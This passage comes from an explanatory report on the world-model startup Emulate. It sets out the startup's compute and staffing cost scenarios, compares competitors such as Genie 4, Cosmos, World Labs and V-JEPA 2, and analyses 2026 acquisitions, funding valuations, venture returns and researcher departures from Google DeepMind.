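| Training and experiments | 2,000 H100s at $3 an hour | $53 million | 5,000 B200s at $9.52 an hour | $417 million |
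| Serving users | 100,000 people, one hour a week at $2 | $10 million | 1 million people, one hour a week at $4 | $208 million |
| Staff | 60 people at $500,000 | $30 million | 200 people at $1 million | $200 million |
| Data | mostly games | $10 million | games and robots | $50 million |
| Offices, equipment, lawyers and so on | assumed | $5 million | assumed | $25 million |
| Total | | $108 million | | $900 million |
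| $700 million would last | | 6.5 years | | 9 months |

If the company raised only $500 million, the money would last 4.6 years or less than seven months.

The cheap plan is modest but realistic. Embo (2026), a startup that plans to train a world model from scratch on internet video and then refine it with a fleet of humanoid robots, has raised $110 million, about what the cheap plan costs in a year. Its team has trained models across 70,000 GPUs. Renting that many at $3 per GPU-hour would use up Embo's round in 22 days and the $700 million Emulate is seeking in less than five months.

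The cheap plan limits the size of the models Emulate could train. Its 2,000 chips would take two years to train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier table, even if they ran no experiments in that time. The expensive plan's chips could do it in a little over four months. Emulate could survive for a long time on the cheap plan but still fall behind competitors with more chips.

Income from customers would help, but perhaps not much. If each of the million users in the expensive plan paid $10 a month, Emulate would take in $120 million a year and the $700 million would last about eleven months instead of nine.

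Spending would probably start near the cheap plan's rate and grow, because hiring people and building a product take time. If it rose steadily from that rate to the expensive plan's over two years, $700 million would last about 20 months. Emulate would have to start looking for more money well before then, perhaps with only one large model to show investors.

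## Who else is building world models, and how do their methods differ?

Emulate's competitors disagree about what a world model should predict. Google DeepMind, Odyssey and Nvidia generate video. Embo also predicts video, but to train a robot's controller. World Labs builds scenes in 3D. AMI Labs, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded in Paris after leaving Meta, predicts abstract descriptions of what will happen instead of pictures. No method is best for everything, because a game needs pictures but a robot choosing its next movement may do better without them.

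### What Genie 4 adds

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, almost six weeks after the first reports of Emulate's funding talks. The founders had left by then, but Hadsell and colleagues name all three among the model's core contributors. Most of that list is alphabetical, but seven names come first, out of order. Parker-Holder's is one of them, which suggests a leading role. Emulate's founders therefore probably know much of Genie 4's design, not just Genie 3's.

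Genie 4 generates sound along with the picture, so leaves crunch underfoot and characters can speak to the user. Users can also type instructions during a session to change the weather, move the camera or add a character. Genie 3 could do some of this, but the first public version of Project Genie left it out.

Google's Genie 4 uses models from the Gemini family for two jobs. Gemini Omni helps make the worlds look and behave like real ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash works like a film director, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds* (Gangwar, 2026). It breaks a request into smaller steps, checks the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and changes the remaining steps if the user intervenes. If someone asks for a robot arm that fills a laboratory plate and sets off tiny sparks, Gemini might first have the arm lower its pipette, then add the liquid, and add the sparks only once the liquid has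 reached the plate.

This division of labour makes sense given the memory problem. A plan of 40 words takes up about 50 tokens, while video at 1,000 tokens a frame adds 24,000 a second. Gemini can therefore keep track of a long sequence of events with far fewer tokens than the part that draws the frames. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more of these "hybrid world models", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026).

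Text is less suited to controlling a simulated robot. In one of Google DeepMind's experiments, a Gemini model plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions. A caption such as "pick up the cup" doesn't specify how each joint should move, so Genie 4 can show what success would look like but not whether a particular gripper movement would achieve it, which is what a robot has to learn. Google DeepMind calls this work early and may have other controls it hasn't shown.

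At launch, only selected testers could use Genie 4. Google has since opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers and to developers through its Gemini API, which lets other companies' software use Google's models. If Emulate sells access to a general simulator, it will compete with that service from the start.

### Does Genie 4 stay consistent for one minute or two?

Gangwar and Slashdot both report that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. But Google DeepMind had described Genie 3's worlds as largely consistent for several minutes, which is longer than the figure reported for Genie 4. The discrepancy arises because the reports mix up different measurements.

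| What is measured | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| How far back the model remembers a change | up to a minute | no official figure |
| How long a world stays largely consistent | a few minutes | up to two minutes in press reports |
| How long a session can last | a few minutes, but 60 seconds in Project Genie | "around a minute" according to Google DeepMind |

Genie 3's memory and the length of a Project Genie session were both limited to one minute, so either could be the figure that doubled. *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (gen-ai.news, 2026), a short news summary, reports that the maximum length of an experience rose from one minute to about two, which suggests that the session limit doubled.

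Even that is doubtful, because the official page lists "around a minute of continuous interaction" among Genie 4's limitations. The model may be able to run for two minutes at best, but only one in the public version. Higher picture quality and sound may also have made long sessions more expensive, but Google DeepMind doesn't give a reason.

A one-minute session can't show whether a model remembers events from two minutes earlier, so it isn't established that Genie 4 remembers more than Genie 3 or runs for longer. Hadsell and colleagues shortened the recordings they published, so those can't settle the question either. Genie 4's clearer improvements are in realism, sound and control. Hadsell and colleagues acknowledge that details and objects can still change over time, particularly in longer sessions, after several complicated instructions, or as the user moves around.

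### Odyssey, Nvidia and Embo also start with video

Odyssey is probably the startup most like Emulate in its methods. Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke, who had both worked on self-driving cars, founded the company. Its models now generate a world frame by frame in response to the user, as Genie does. Odyssey's earlier Explorer, presented in December 2024, turned a picture into a 3D scene, but by May 2025 the company had switched to interactive video.

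Odyssey described an unusual way of limiting drift in that first video system. It trained the model on a broad range of video, then on a smaller number of places it had filmed densely. This made the model more stable but less general, a tradeoff that would suit a customer who needs one warehouse simulated well better than a product that promises any world a user can describe.

Nvidia's Cosmos is a family of world models that anyone can download, adapt and use commercially. Nvidia trained the first versions, released in January 2025, on about 100 million clips selected from 20 million hours of video. Cosmos-Predict2.5, which followed in October 2025, continues a scene from text, a picture or a short video. It comes in versions with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. The basic model produces clips rather than a world that responds to each key press, but developers can train it further to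 take a robot's movements as input.

A companion model, Cosmos-Transfer, works with a conventional simulator instead of replacing it. The simulator calculates where objects are and how they move, then passes on a simple picture such as a depth map, in which each pixel records a distance. Cosmos-Transfer generates realistic video that follows this picture. For example, the simulator determines when and how a cup falls, and Cosmos-Transfer can show that fall in many different kitchens. The developer still has to build the original scene.

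Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so it can afford to give world models away if they lead customers to buy more computing. Emulate would have to offer something clearly better. Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5 leaves room for improvement, since in one of the robot tests described earlier it failed to show any of the real robot's successes.

Embo introduced itself on 23 November 2026 and plans to use a world model in its own robots. The model will learn from internet video and the company's humanoid robots, then practise by reinforcement learning, including in scenarios that it generates. The company argues that demonstrations can teach a robot to repeat a task but can't cover every object and situation it will meet.

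Embo's team includes people who developed Dreamer and Diffusion Forcing, and its approach resembles a much larger version of the Minecraft experiment in which an agent practised inside its own world model. Because a robot company's customers may never see the generated video, Embo can accept worse-looking video than a company selling virtual worlds can, as long as it teaches the robot the right movements. Embo has not yet published results for its robots.

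### How World Labs builds a scene that stays put

World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, takes a different approach to consistency. Its model Marble turns text, pictures, video or a rough 3D layout into a 3D scene that the user can explore or export to other software, including game engines.

Marble's scenes can take the form of Gaussian splats, a method that Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues introduced in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023). A splat is a soft, partly transparent blob with a position, size, direction, colour and opacity. Together, millions of splats look like solid objects. To draw one pixel, the program finds the splats along the line of sight and adds up their colours, from front to back:

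pixel colour = sum of (colour of each splat × its opacity × share of light not blocked by the splats in front)

If a red splat with 60% opacity lies in front of a solid blue one, the pixel is 60% red and 40% blue. This stage needs no neural network, so an ordinary computer can redraw the view many times a second.

The original method stores 59 four-byte numbers for each splat, so a scene with two million splats takes about 0.5 gigabytes, however long the user explores it. The video model in the earlier example needed 1.3 terabytes to keep one minute of video in memory.

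Marble still needs something else, such as a game engine or another model, to control the movement of water, people and falling objects. It is therefore better suited to designing a building or a game level, and Genie to simulating an event.

World Labs has also tried to combine the two. RTFM, a model it presented in October 2025, generates frames in real time but also records the camera's position and direction for each one. When the user returns to a place, the program retrieves earlier frames of that place instead of searching the whole history. This might solve much of the forgetting problem, but it works best when things stay where they were, because an earlier frame of an empty chair won't show that someone has since sat down.

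### How V-JEPA 2 predicts without drawing

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that describes something, such as part of a picture. A JEPA turns both the known and the missing parts of a video into embeddings. It then predicts the missing part's embedding from the known part's, without having to produce the missing pixels.

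The clearest published example for robots is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun worked on at Meta. Assran, Bardes, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of internet video as follows:

1. The program divides a clip into small blocks and hides most of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into features, the numbers in their embeddings.
3. A second, slowly changing copy of the encoder receives the whole clip and produces features for the hidden blocks. These are the targets.
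4. A predictor receives the visible features and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimates the missing features.
5. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the estimates and the targets:

error = average of |predicted feature − target feature|

If the encoder produced the same numbers for every video, the predictor would always be right but the features would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, training updates the second encoder only through a moving average of the first encoder's settings, so the two can't immediately converge on a trivial answer. This works well in practice, though it doesn't guarantee useful features.

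Training encourages the encoder to leave out unpredictable details. If a tree is moving in the wind, features that record the position of every leaf would increase the error because they are harder to predict than features that record only that the tree is moving in the wind.

This first stage doesn't involve actions. Assran and colleagues then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It receives the features of the current frame and a movement of the arm, and predicts the features of the next frame. To make the robot do something, the researchers gave it a photograph of the desired result. The program then searched for the movement that would bring the scene closest to that photograph:

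best movement = the one with the smallest |predicted features after the movement − features of the goal|

It tried many random movements, kept the best, tried new ones similar to those, and repeated this several times. The robot then made the best movement, took another picture and started again.

The method worked in two laboratories that were not in the training recordings. But to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, it needed photographs of the intermediate steps as well as the final result, and someone who wants a kitchen tidied would rather ask in words. The results were also sensitive to the camera's position.

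| Developer | What its model predicts | Best suited to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Odyssey | the next video frame | worlds that people can watch and explore | drift, forgetting and the cost of each user |
| Nvidia | video, which others can adapt | developers with their own data | needs further training for each robot |
| World Labs | a 3D scene | places that must stay the same | movement and change |
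| AMI Labs | abstract features | choosing actions quickly | produces no picture to inspect |
| Embo | video and a robot's actions | controlling robots | no published robot results yet |

### Does predicting pixels waste a model's capacity?

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun objected to generating every detail because most of what a camera records is impossible to predict and irrelevant to a decision. A car's controller needs to know whether a pedestrian will step into the road, not how each leaf behind the pedestrian will move. But a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 high covers only 0.13% of a 720p frame, while trees might cover 30%. If every pixel counts equally in training, better predictions of the trees can reduce the model's error much more than better predictions of the pedestrian.

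One reply from developers of video models is that their models now predict compressed frames, which leave out some fine detail, instead of raw pixels. But a compressed frame still has to contain enough to redraw the trees, so compression reduces the waste without eliminating it.

Another reply is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. An encoder trained to ignore details that are hard to predict could leave a robot unable to notice a thin crack in a glass or the edge of a transparent bag. Embo argues that predicting video teaches a model about objects, physical contact and the way tasks unfold. A model that must draw the hand, the cup and the gap between them is less likely to leave one out.

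Video models can also represent several possible futures by choosing one at random each time they run. V-JEPA 2's predictor gives a single prediction, which may be a compromise between the possible futures. LeCun's 2022 proposal includes an extra variable that would allow several predictions, but V-JEPA 2 doesn't use one.

Assran and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, comparing V-JEPA 2 with an early Cosmos model on a real robot arm. They trained the Cosmos model further on the same kind of robot recordings and used both models to search for movements.

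| | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Time to choose each movement | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Reached a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasped a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasped a box | 20% | 20% |
| Picked up a cup and placed it | 80% | 0% |
| Picked up a box and placed it | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 tested 800 possible movements in each of ten rounds, while Cosmos tested only 80 per round and so had less chance of finding a good one. Each prediction works out to about 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2 and 300 with Cosmos, so predicting features was about 150 times as fast.

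This is good evidence for LeCun's view that a robot can plan without generating images of the future, but weaker evidence that pixel prediction can't work. V-JEPA 2's own developers ran the comparison, with few attempts at each task, and the two models differed in size and training as well as in what they predicted. Video models have also become much faster. At Genie 3's speed of 42 milliseconds a frame, the 800 predictions that took Cosmos four minutes would take 34 seconds. A robot can also avoid this search by practising in a video model beforehand and then acting without it, as the robots in the World-Gymnast experiment did.

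A second experiment, in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models can detect impossible events. Each model was shown pairs of videos, one possible and one in which, for example, an object vanished. It chose correctly if its prediction was further from what happened in the impossible video than in the possible one. An earlier version of V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs in the IntPhys test, while a model trained to predict pixels did little better than guessing. On two other tests V-JEPA scored between 60% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. On *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test with more complex scenes, most models scored close to chance. Predicting features seems to help a model learn some simple physics, but it hasn't yet produced anything like a person's understanding.

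Other evidence favors reconstructing pictures. When Dreamer's developers removed parts of its training to see which mattered, they found that it depended mainly on learning to reconstruct pictures. Without that, the agent had to learn what was important from its rewards, which are rare in many tasks. But they didn't compare Dreamer with a JEPA, which, like reconstruction, can learn from video without rewards. None of these experiments settles the dispute, because none compares two large models trained on the same data with the same computing power that differ only in what they predict.

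The two methods can also work together. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a system where a video model generates several candidates and V-JEPA 2 favours those that are easier to predict. The system scored 62.6% on the Physics-IQ test and won a 2025 competition based on that test. So V-JEPA 2 had learned something about motion that the video model had not used, even though V-JEPA 2 could not have generated the video itself. A company like Emulate may be able to respond to LeCun's criticism by adding models like V-JEPA 2 to its video models rather than abandoning video.

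### Which world-model companies were bought in autumn 2026?

Buyers announced deals for three companies in this market between September and November, although one of them left the world models behind.

The first was AMD, which makes AI chips. World Labs (2026) announced on 28 September that it had signed an agreement to join AMD and that Li would become AMD's chief scientist. The two companies had already worked together to run World Labs' models on AMD's chips. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the price as $8.2 billion, and *AMD is acquiring AI company World Labs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that AMD will pay entirely in shares. World Labs expected the deal to close by the end of 2026, if regulators approved.

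In October the American carmaker Rivian bought Third Dimension AI, a British startup with 15 employees, for an undisclosed price. The startup's software turns pictures and video into editable 3D scenes, according to Browning (2026) in *Rivian buys UK AI startup to develop self-driving technology*. Rivian's cars upload 400,000 driving clips a day, which the company wants to rebuild as simulations, Lambert (2026) reports in *Rivian buys startup to turn 400,000 daily clips into 3D sims*. This method is closer to World Labs' than to Genie's, and the purchase gives Rivian control of both the data and the simulator.

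In a deal announced on 23 November, Amazon is buying the Israeli startup Decart's software for running AI models more cheaply and hiring its founders and technical staff. Decart also developed Oasis, the Minecraft world model that Dreamer 4 outperformed, and Lucy, which edits live video. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*, says that the deal excludes the newest versions of both models, Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3. Decart would keep those versions without the people who built them.

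Amazon would also pay more for Decart’s founders than for its world models. The three founders stand to share $4.8 billion, or 64% of the reported total, and must stay for five years to collect it all, according to Dina (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*. Regulators still have to approve the deal.

Decart's year also shows that reported talks may or may not lead to a deal. Anthropic reportedly considered buying the company for $6 billion in August and walked away in September, Deutscher notes. Amazon's deal was also uncertain when The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026) covered its interest in October, but Amazon announced the deal six weeks later.

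### What could a new company do that Google would not?

Emulate could sell to Google's competitors. Google's parent company owns Waymo, and Google DeepMind develops models for robots, so other carmakers and robot companies may be reluctant to send Google recordings of their machines failing. They would more easily trust an independent supplier. Rivian's purchase suggests that some companies will prefer to own their simulator, but few robot startups could afford to buy one.

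Emulate could also let customers run its model on their own computers and train it further on private data. Google offers Genie only through its own services. But Nvidia already offers downloadable models, and AMD and World Labs have promised open ones, so this alone would not distinguish Emulate.

A narrower product may be a better opportunity for Emulate. Genie 4 has to serve filmmakers, teachers and people who want to explore fantasy worlds, and the public controls it with a keyboard, a mouse and text. Emulate could build a model that takes a robot's exact movements as input, runs for an hour, and remembers where everything is. It wouldn't need sound or beautiful pictures. Google could build this too, since its robotics team has already adapted the video generator Veo to a robot's movements, but it may not give such a product many chips while it needs them for Gemini and millions of subscribers.

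Emulate would have to replace two Google models that Genie 4 relies on. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which handles planning, is fairly easy to replace because several companies sell access to capable language models. Gemini Omni, which provides knowledge of how the world looks, is harder to replace. Emulate would have to train a large video model of its own or start with an open one such as Cosmos, which its competitors can also download.

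## Why do investors pay so much for companies without a product?

Investors in a company like Emulate pay for a small chance of a very large success and a better chance that a bigger company will buy the team if that doesn't happen. At $3.7 billion, investing is reasonable only if Emulate's chance of becoming worth about $60 billion is well above one in twenty.

### How Emulate's price compares

Several young companies working on world models, robots or new kinds of AI raised comparable sums in 2026.

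| Company and age | Date in 2026 | Raised | Valuation | Share sold | Product at the time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs, about 2 years | 18 February | $1 billion | undisclosed | unknown | Marble | confirmed |
| AMI Labs, under 3 months | 10 March | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion pre-money, so $4.53 billion post-money | 22.7% | none | confirmed |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 5 months | 27 April | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion post-money | 21.6% | none | confirmed |
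| Recursive Superintelligence, a few months | 13 May | $650 million | $4.65 billion, probably post-money | 14.0% | none | confirmed |
| Odyssey, 2 to 3 years | 17 June | $310 million | $1.45 billion post-money | 21.4% | interactive video tools | confirmed |
| Emulate, about a month | 17 September | up to $700 million | $3.7 billion, probably post-money | 18.9% | none | reported talks |
| Genesis AI, about 2 years | 17 November | $500 million | $3.5 billion post-money | 14.3% | Eno, a robot | confirmed |
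| Embo, age undisclosed | 23 November | $110 million | undisclosed | unknown | none | confirmed |

The confirmed rounds are much better documented than Emulate's. Cooley, the law firm that advised Ineffable, published the terms in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). World Labs (2026) confirmed its own round but gave no valuation. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports a $3.5 billion valuation for AMI Labs that excludes the new money, while EconoTimes' *Genesis AI Raises $500 Million to Expand Its Robot Business* (2026) gives the same figure for Genesis AI with the new money included. Counting the new money in both cases, investors therefore valued AMI at about $1 billion more than Genesis, although both valuations are reported as $3.5 billion.

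Recursive's $4.65 billion valuation appears to be post-money. GV, the Google venture capital arm that co-led the round, gives the figure in its post *Recursive Superintelligence* without specifying whether it is pre-money or post-money. But the Financial Times had earlier reported a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*, and adding the $650 million raised gives exactly $4.65 billion.

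Emulate's price is high but not unusual among these companies, and it follows largely from the amount the founders want to raise. The companies with known valuations sold between 14% and 23% of their shares, because founders who sell much more have little left to offer in later rounds. If a company needs $700 million for computing and wants to sell about a fifth of itself, its post-money valuation has to be around $3.5 billion. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of what three researchers and an idea are worth, but investors still have to be willing to pay the price.

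Odyssey, which generates interactive video much as Genie does, had 55 employees and working tools in June, yet its investors valued it at less than half of Emulate's reported valuation. One possible explanation is that an older company's results show its limits as well as its strengths, while a new company has no results to contradict its promises. Another is that Emulate's founders helped build the leading system of this kind. Competition among investors may also raise valuations. Recursive's round attracted so much interest that The Decoder thought it might reach $1 billion.

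Experience at Google DeepMind doesn't guarantee that founders can raise as much as Emulate is seeking. *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Embo's founders, Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan, are former DeepMind researchers. They built the Dreamer 4 agent, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, but raised less than a sixth of Emulate's target. The Information reports that Sherry Yang, a New York University professor and DeepMind researcher, has discussed raising $100 million for One World AI, and that Joel Jang, formerly of Nvidia, has discussed raising tens of millions for Dream Labs. A list of the largest rounds leaves out most companies like these.

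### What a tenfold return would require

GV explains its investment in Recursive by arguing that companies that define a new market are "human capital companies at their core". On this view, very few people have trained the most advanced systems, and what they learned from failed attempts is not in their papers. An investor who wants that knowledge has to back them when they leave their employers, even if they have no product.

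Venture capital firms can accept that most of these investments will fail. Suppose a fund makes 20 equal investments. Twelve return nothing, five return the original money, two return three times as much and one returns thirty times as much. The fund gets back 41 units for the 20 it invested, so it roughly doubles its money, even though the other 19 investments lose 42% overall.

The price paid at the start limits how big a success can be. For an investor who buys shares at a post-money valuation of $3.7 billion, a tenfold return requires the company to be worth $37 billion if it never issues another share. But Emulate would almost certainly need more money, and each new round reduces the existing investors' percentage. This is called dilution. If later rounds dilute the early investors by 40%, they keep 60% of their original percentage:

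value needed = 10 × $3.7 billion ÷ 0.6 = $61.7 billion

An investor who put in $350 million would start with 9.5% of the company and end with 5.7%, which would be worth $3.5 billion at that value. If $3.7 billion is the pre-money valuation, the company would have to be worth $73 billion for the investor's final stake to be worth the same amount.

To justify a $62 billion valuation at ten times annual sales, Emulate would need $6.2 billion in annual sales. That would take 26 million people paying $20 a month, or 2,000 robot and car makers each paying $3.1 million a year.

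A smaller success could still be worthwhile. AMD has agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. If a buyer paid that much for Emulate before any further dilution, Emulate's investors would get 2.2 times their money. World Labs' own investors may get less. Bloomberg reported in January that the company was discussing a valuation of about $5 billion, and investors who bought in at that valuation would get about 1.6 times their money from AMD's offer.

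Investors also have some protection if the company later sells for less than the valuation they paid. Venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders and staff receive anything. If Emulate raised $700 million on such terms and later sold for $1 billion, its investors could take $700 million instead of the $189 million that their 18.9% would bring. The founders and staff would share the remaining $300 million. Emulate's terms are not public, but this protection is so common that a headline valuation often overstates what the founders' ordinary shares are worth.

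The next table combines these outcomes. The probabilities are invented, and each "adds" column multiplies a probability by the return.

| Outcome | Return | Cautious probability | Adds | Optimistic probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulate becomes worth $62 billion | 10 times | 5% | 0.50 | 20% | 2.00 |
| A buyer pays as much as AMD for World Labs | 2.2 times | 15% | 0.33 | 20% | 0.44 |
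| A buyer takes the team and investors get their money back | 1 time | 30% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Investors lose everything | 0 | 50% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Average return | | | 1.13 times | | 2.74 times |

Over seven years, the cautious average works out to a return of less than 2% a year, which a savings account might beat, and the optimistic average to about 15.5%. Most of the difference comes from the top row, so sales to larger companies reduce the risk but can't make the investment worthwhile.

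### What happened to earlier startups?

Huge early rounds for well-known AI researchers began only a few years ago, so there is little history to judge them by. The prices of the three 2024 deals in this table come from press reports.

| Company | Founders came from | Early round | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Google DeepMind and Meta | €105 million at €240 million, 2023 | valued at €11.7 billion in September 2025 |
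| Inflection AI | DeepMind and elsewhere | $1.3 billion at $4 billion, 2023 | Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff in 2024, and paid about $650 million |
| Adept | Google and OpenAI | $350 million at about $1 billion, 2023 | two founders left within about a year; Amazon hired the third and much of the team in 2024, and paid about $330 million |
| Character.AI | Google | $150 million at $1 billion, 2023 | Google rehired both founders in 2024, and paid about $2.7 billion |
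| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI and elsewhere | $1 billion at $5 billion, 2024 | valued at $32 billion in April 2025; one founder, the chief executive, left for Meta that summer |
| Thinking Machines Lab | mainly OpenAI | $2 billion at $12 billion, 2025 | by January 2026 one founder had left for Meta and two for OpenAI |

Microsoft hired the people it wanted from Inflection and paid to license its technology, rather than buying the company outright. Amazon did the same with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Each startup used the money to pay its investors. Inflection's investors reportedly received between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had put in, Adept's roughly got their money back, and Character.AI's got about 2.5 times their investment. These results support the idea that a famous team limits an investor's losses, but none comes near a tenfold return.

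Mistral is an example of how much the starting price matters. Lightspeed led its seed round and Index took part, and the same two firms would lead Emulate's. By September 2025, their Mistral shares had gained almost 49-fold on paper, before dilution. For a tenfold return, also before dilution, Mistral had to be worth only €2.4 billion, which is less than Emulate's valuation would be from the start.

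Investors hope to repeat the success of Anthropic. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026. Of Anthropic and the six companies in the table, only Anthropic is known to have passed $62 billion. A one-in-seven chance of doing the same would put Emulate between the cautious and the optimistic case. The true rate for well-funded startups is probably lower, because people remember these seven for their prominence. However, some of the seven are young and could still pass $62 billion.

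Losing founders is the more common problem. Five of the six companies in the table lost at least one founder to a larger company, and Adept lost two others before that. This would be especially serious for Emulate, since a pre-money valuation of $3 billion comes to $1 billion for each of the three named founders. Investors usually make founders earn their shares over several years to give them a reason to stay, but a rich competitor can compensate them for the shares they give up by leaving.

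Buyers face the same risk. Google rehired two Character.AI founders in 2024. One of them, Noam Shazeer, has since left for OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

### Reasons to doubt the prices

When LeCun was seeking money for AMI Labs, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's valuation had increased worries about an AI investment bubble because it had no revenue. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has since told the Financial Times that the company needs at least a year of research before its first real-world applications, according to National Technology's *Former Meta AI chief's new AI startup secures $1bn for world models*. AMI had about 20 employees at the time, so its pre-money valuation was about $175 million per employee.

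A research company can make valuable progress before it sells anything, so a lack of revenue doesn't prove that its price is too high. Recursive announced results within months of its funding round. Its automated research system beat a record that people had built up over two years on one public test of AI training, and set new records on two others, according to Amazon (2026). But investors have no good way to work out how much such records should add to a company's price.

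Investors can look at what other investors paid, but these prices are less independent than they appear. Lightspeed and Index, Emulate's two prospective lead investors, already own shares in Ineffable, another London startup founded by a former DeepMind researcher, at an even higher valuation. Lightspeed co-led Ineffable's round in April, and British Business Bank lists Index among the other investors. If the two firms used Ineffable's valuation to price Emulate, they relied partly on their own earlier judgement.

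Nvidia or its venture arm invested in all seven completed rounds in the first table. It reportedly put at least $250 million into Ineffable, almost a quarter of the round (Quartz, 2026). A supplier can afford to pay more for shares than an ordinary investor because some of the money may come back as sales. If Nvidia invests $250 million in a startup and then makes $150 million in profit from selling it chips, the shares have effectively cost Nvidia $100 million. This holds only if the startup would otherwise have bought fewer Nvidia chips, which is doubtful if it has few alternatives to them.

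Cloud providers have a similar interest. Google invested in Ineffable in April, and in July the two announced a partnership for computing power. Amazon invested in Odyssey, which agreed to use Amazon's cloud and latest chips. Recursive signed a multiyear, $410 million contract with Amazon's cloud business, equal to 63% of the money it had raised, though Amazon is not among its named investors.

This criticism applies less to Emulate, because the three investors in the reported talks don't sell chips or cloud computing. But they have their own incentives. Venture capital firms invest mostly other people's money and charge yearly fees for managing it. If a later investor buys shares in Emulate at a higher price, the firms can also report a gain long before anyone knows whether the company will succeed.

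The claim that very few people could do the work is harder to judge. Josephine Kant, head of ventures at the British government's AI investment fund, said few founders "could credibly set out to build" what Ineffable is attempting (Sovereign AI, 2026). She may be right about Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind for years. More people can build world models, since Genie 3 alone had 23 key contributors, and Robbyant, Nvidia and others have published working models. Emulate's founders probably have a lead, but it will shrink as competitors publish more, and investors are paying for a company that may not have a product until much of that lead is gone.

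### Why are researchers leaving Google DeepMind?

On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan covered the change for Fortune, and an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), confirms it.

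Dina points out that Emulate's talks came six weeks after the change on 5 August. The change may not have caused them, since many departures came before it. Silver had left by January. Tim Rocktäschel, who shares credit with Parker-Holder for the original idea of Genie, had co-founded Recursive by the spring. Emulate was founded in August, and its founders have given no public reason for leaving. It was in advanced talks over $700 million by mid-September, so it had probably been in preparation before 5 August.

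The change may have been partly a response to the difficulties that made people leave. Nolan reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, was months late, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. On the day of the announcement, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also left after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean told The New York Times that a team outside a public company has more room to make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest.

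Money is an obvious reason too. If Emulate's three founders equally split a 60% stake in the company after the round, each would hold shares worth about $740 million on paper. Few employees of a large company can earn that much, even in AI.

New companies also make it easier for others to leave. In September Ineffable recruited six people it calls "cofounders", four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). Investors may start looking for such teams years ahead. Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture capital firm Flying Fish, approached Silver in early 2024, two years before he became a director of Ineffable. Flying Fish was the company's first investor, and Gorham is now one of the six recruits.

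Google can still benefit when its researchers leave. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply the company's cloud computing, Google owns part of Ineffable, and GV invested in both Recursive and Odyssey. If one of these startups succeeds, Google will share in the gains and may have a large cloud customer. Neither Google nor GV has been reported as an investor in Emulate.

### What has the British government invested?

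The British state has backed Ineffable through two bodies. The government-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million, and the Sovereign AI Fund invested an undisclosed amount. The fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. Unless the fund invested far more than that, the two together own less than 1% of Ineffable.

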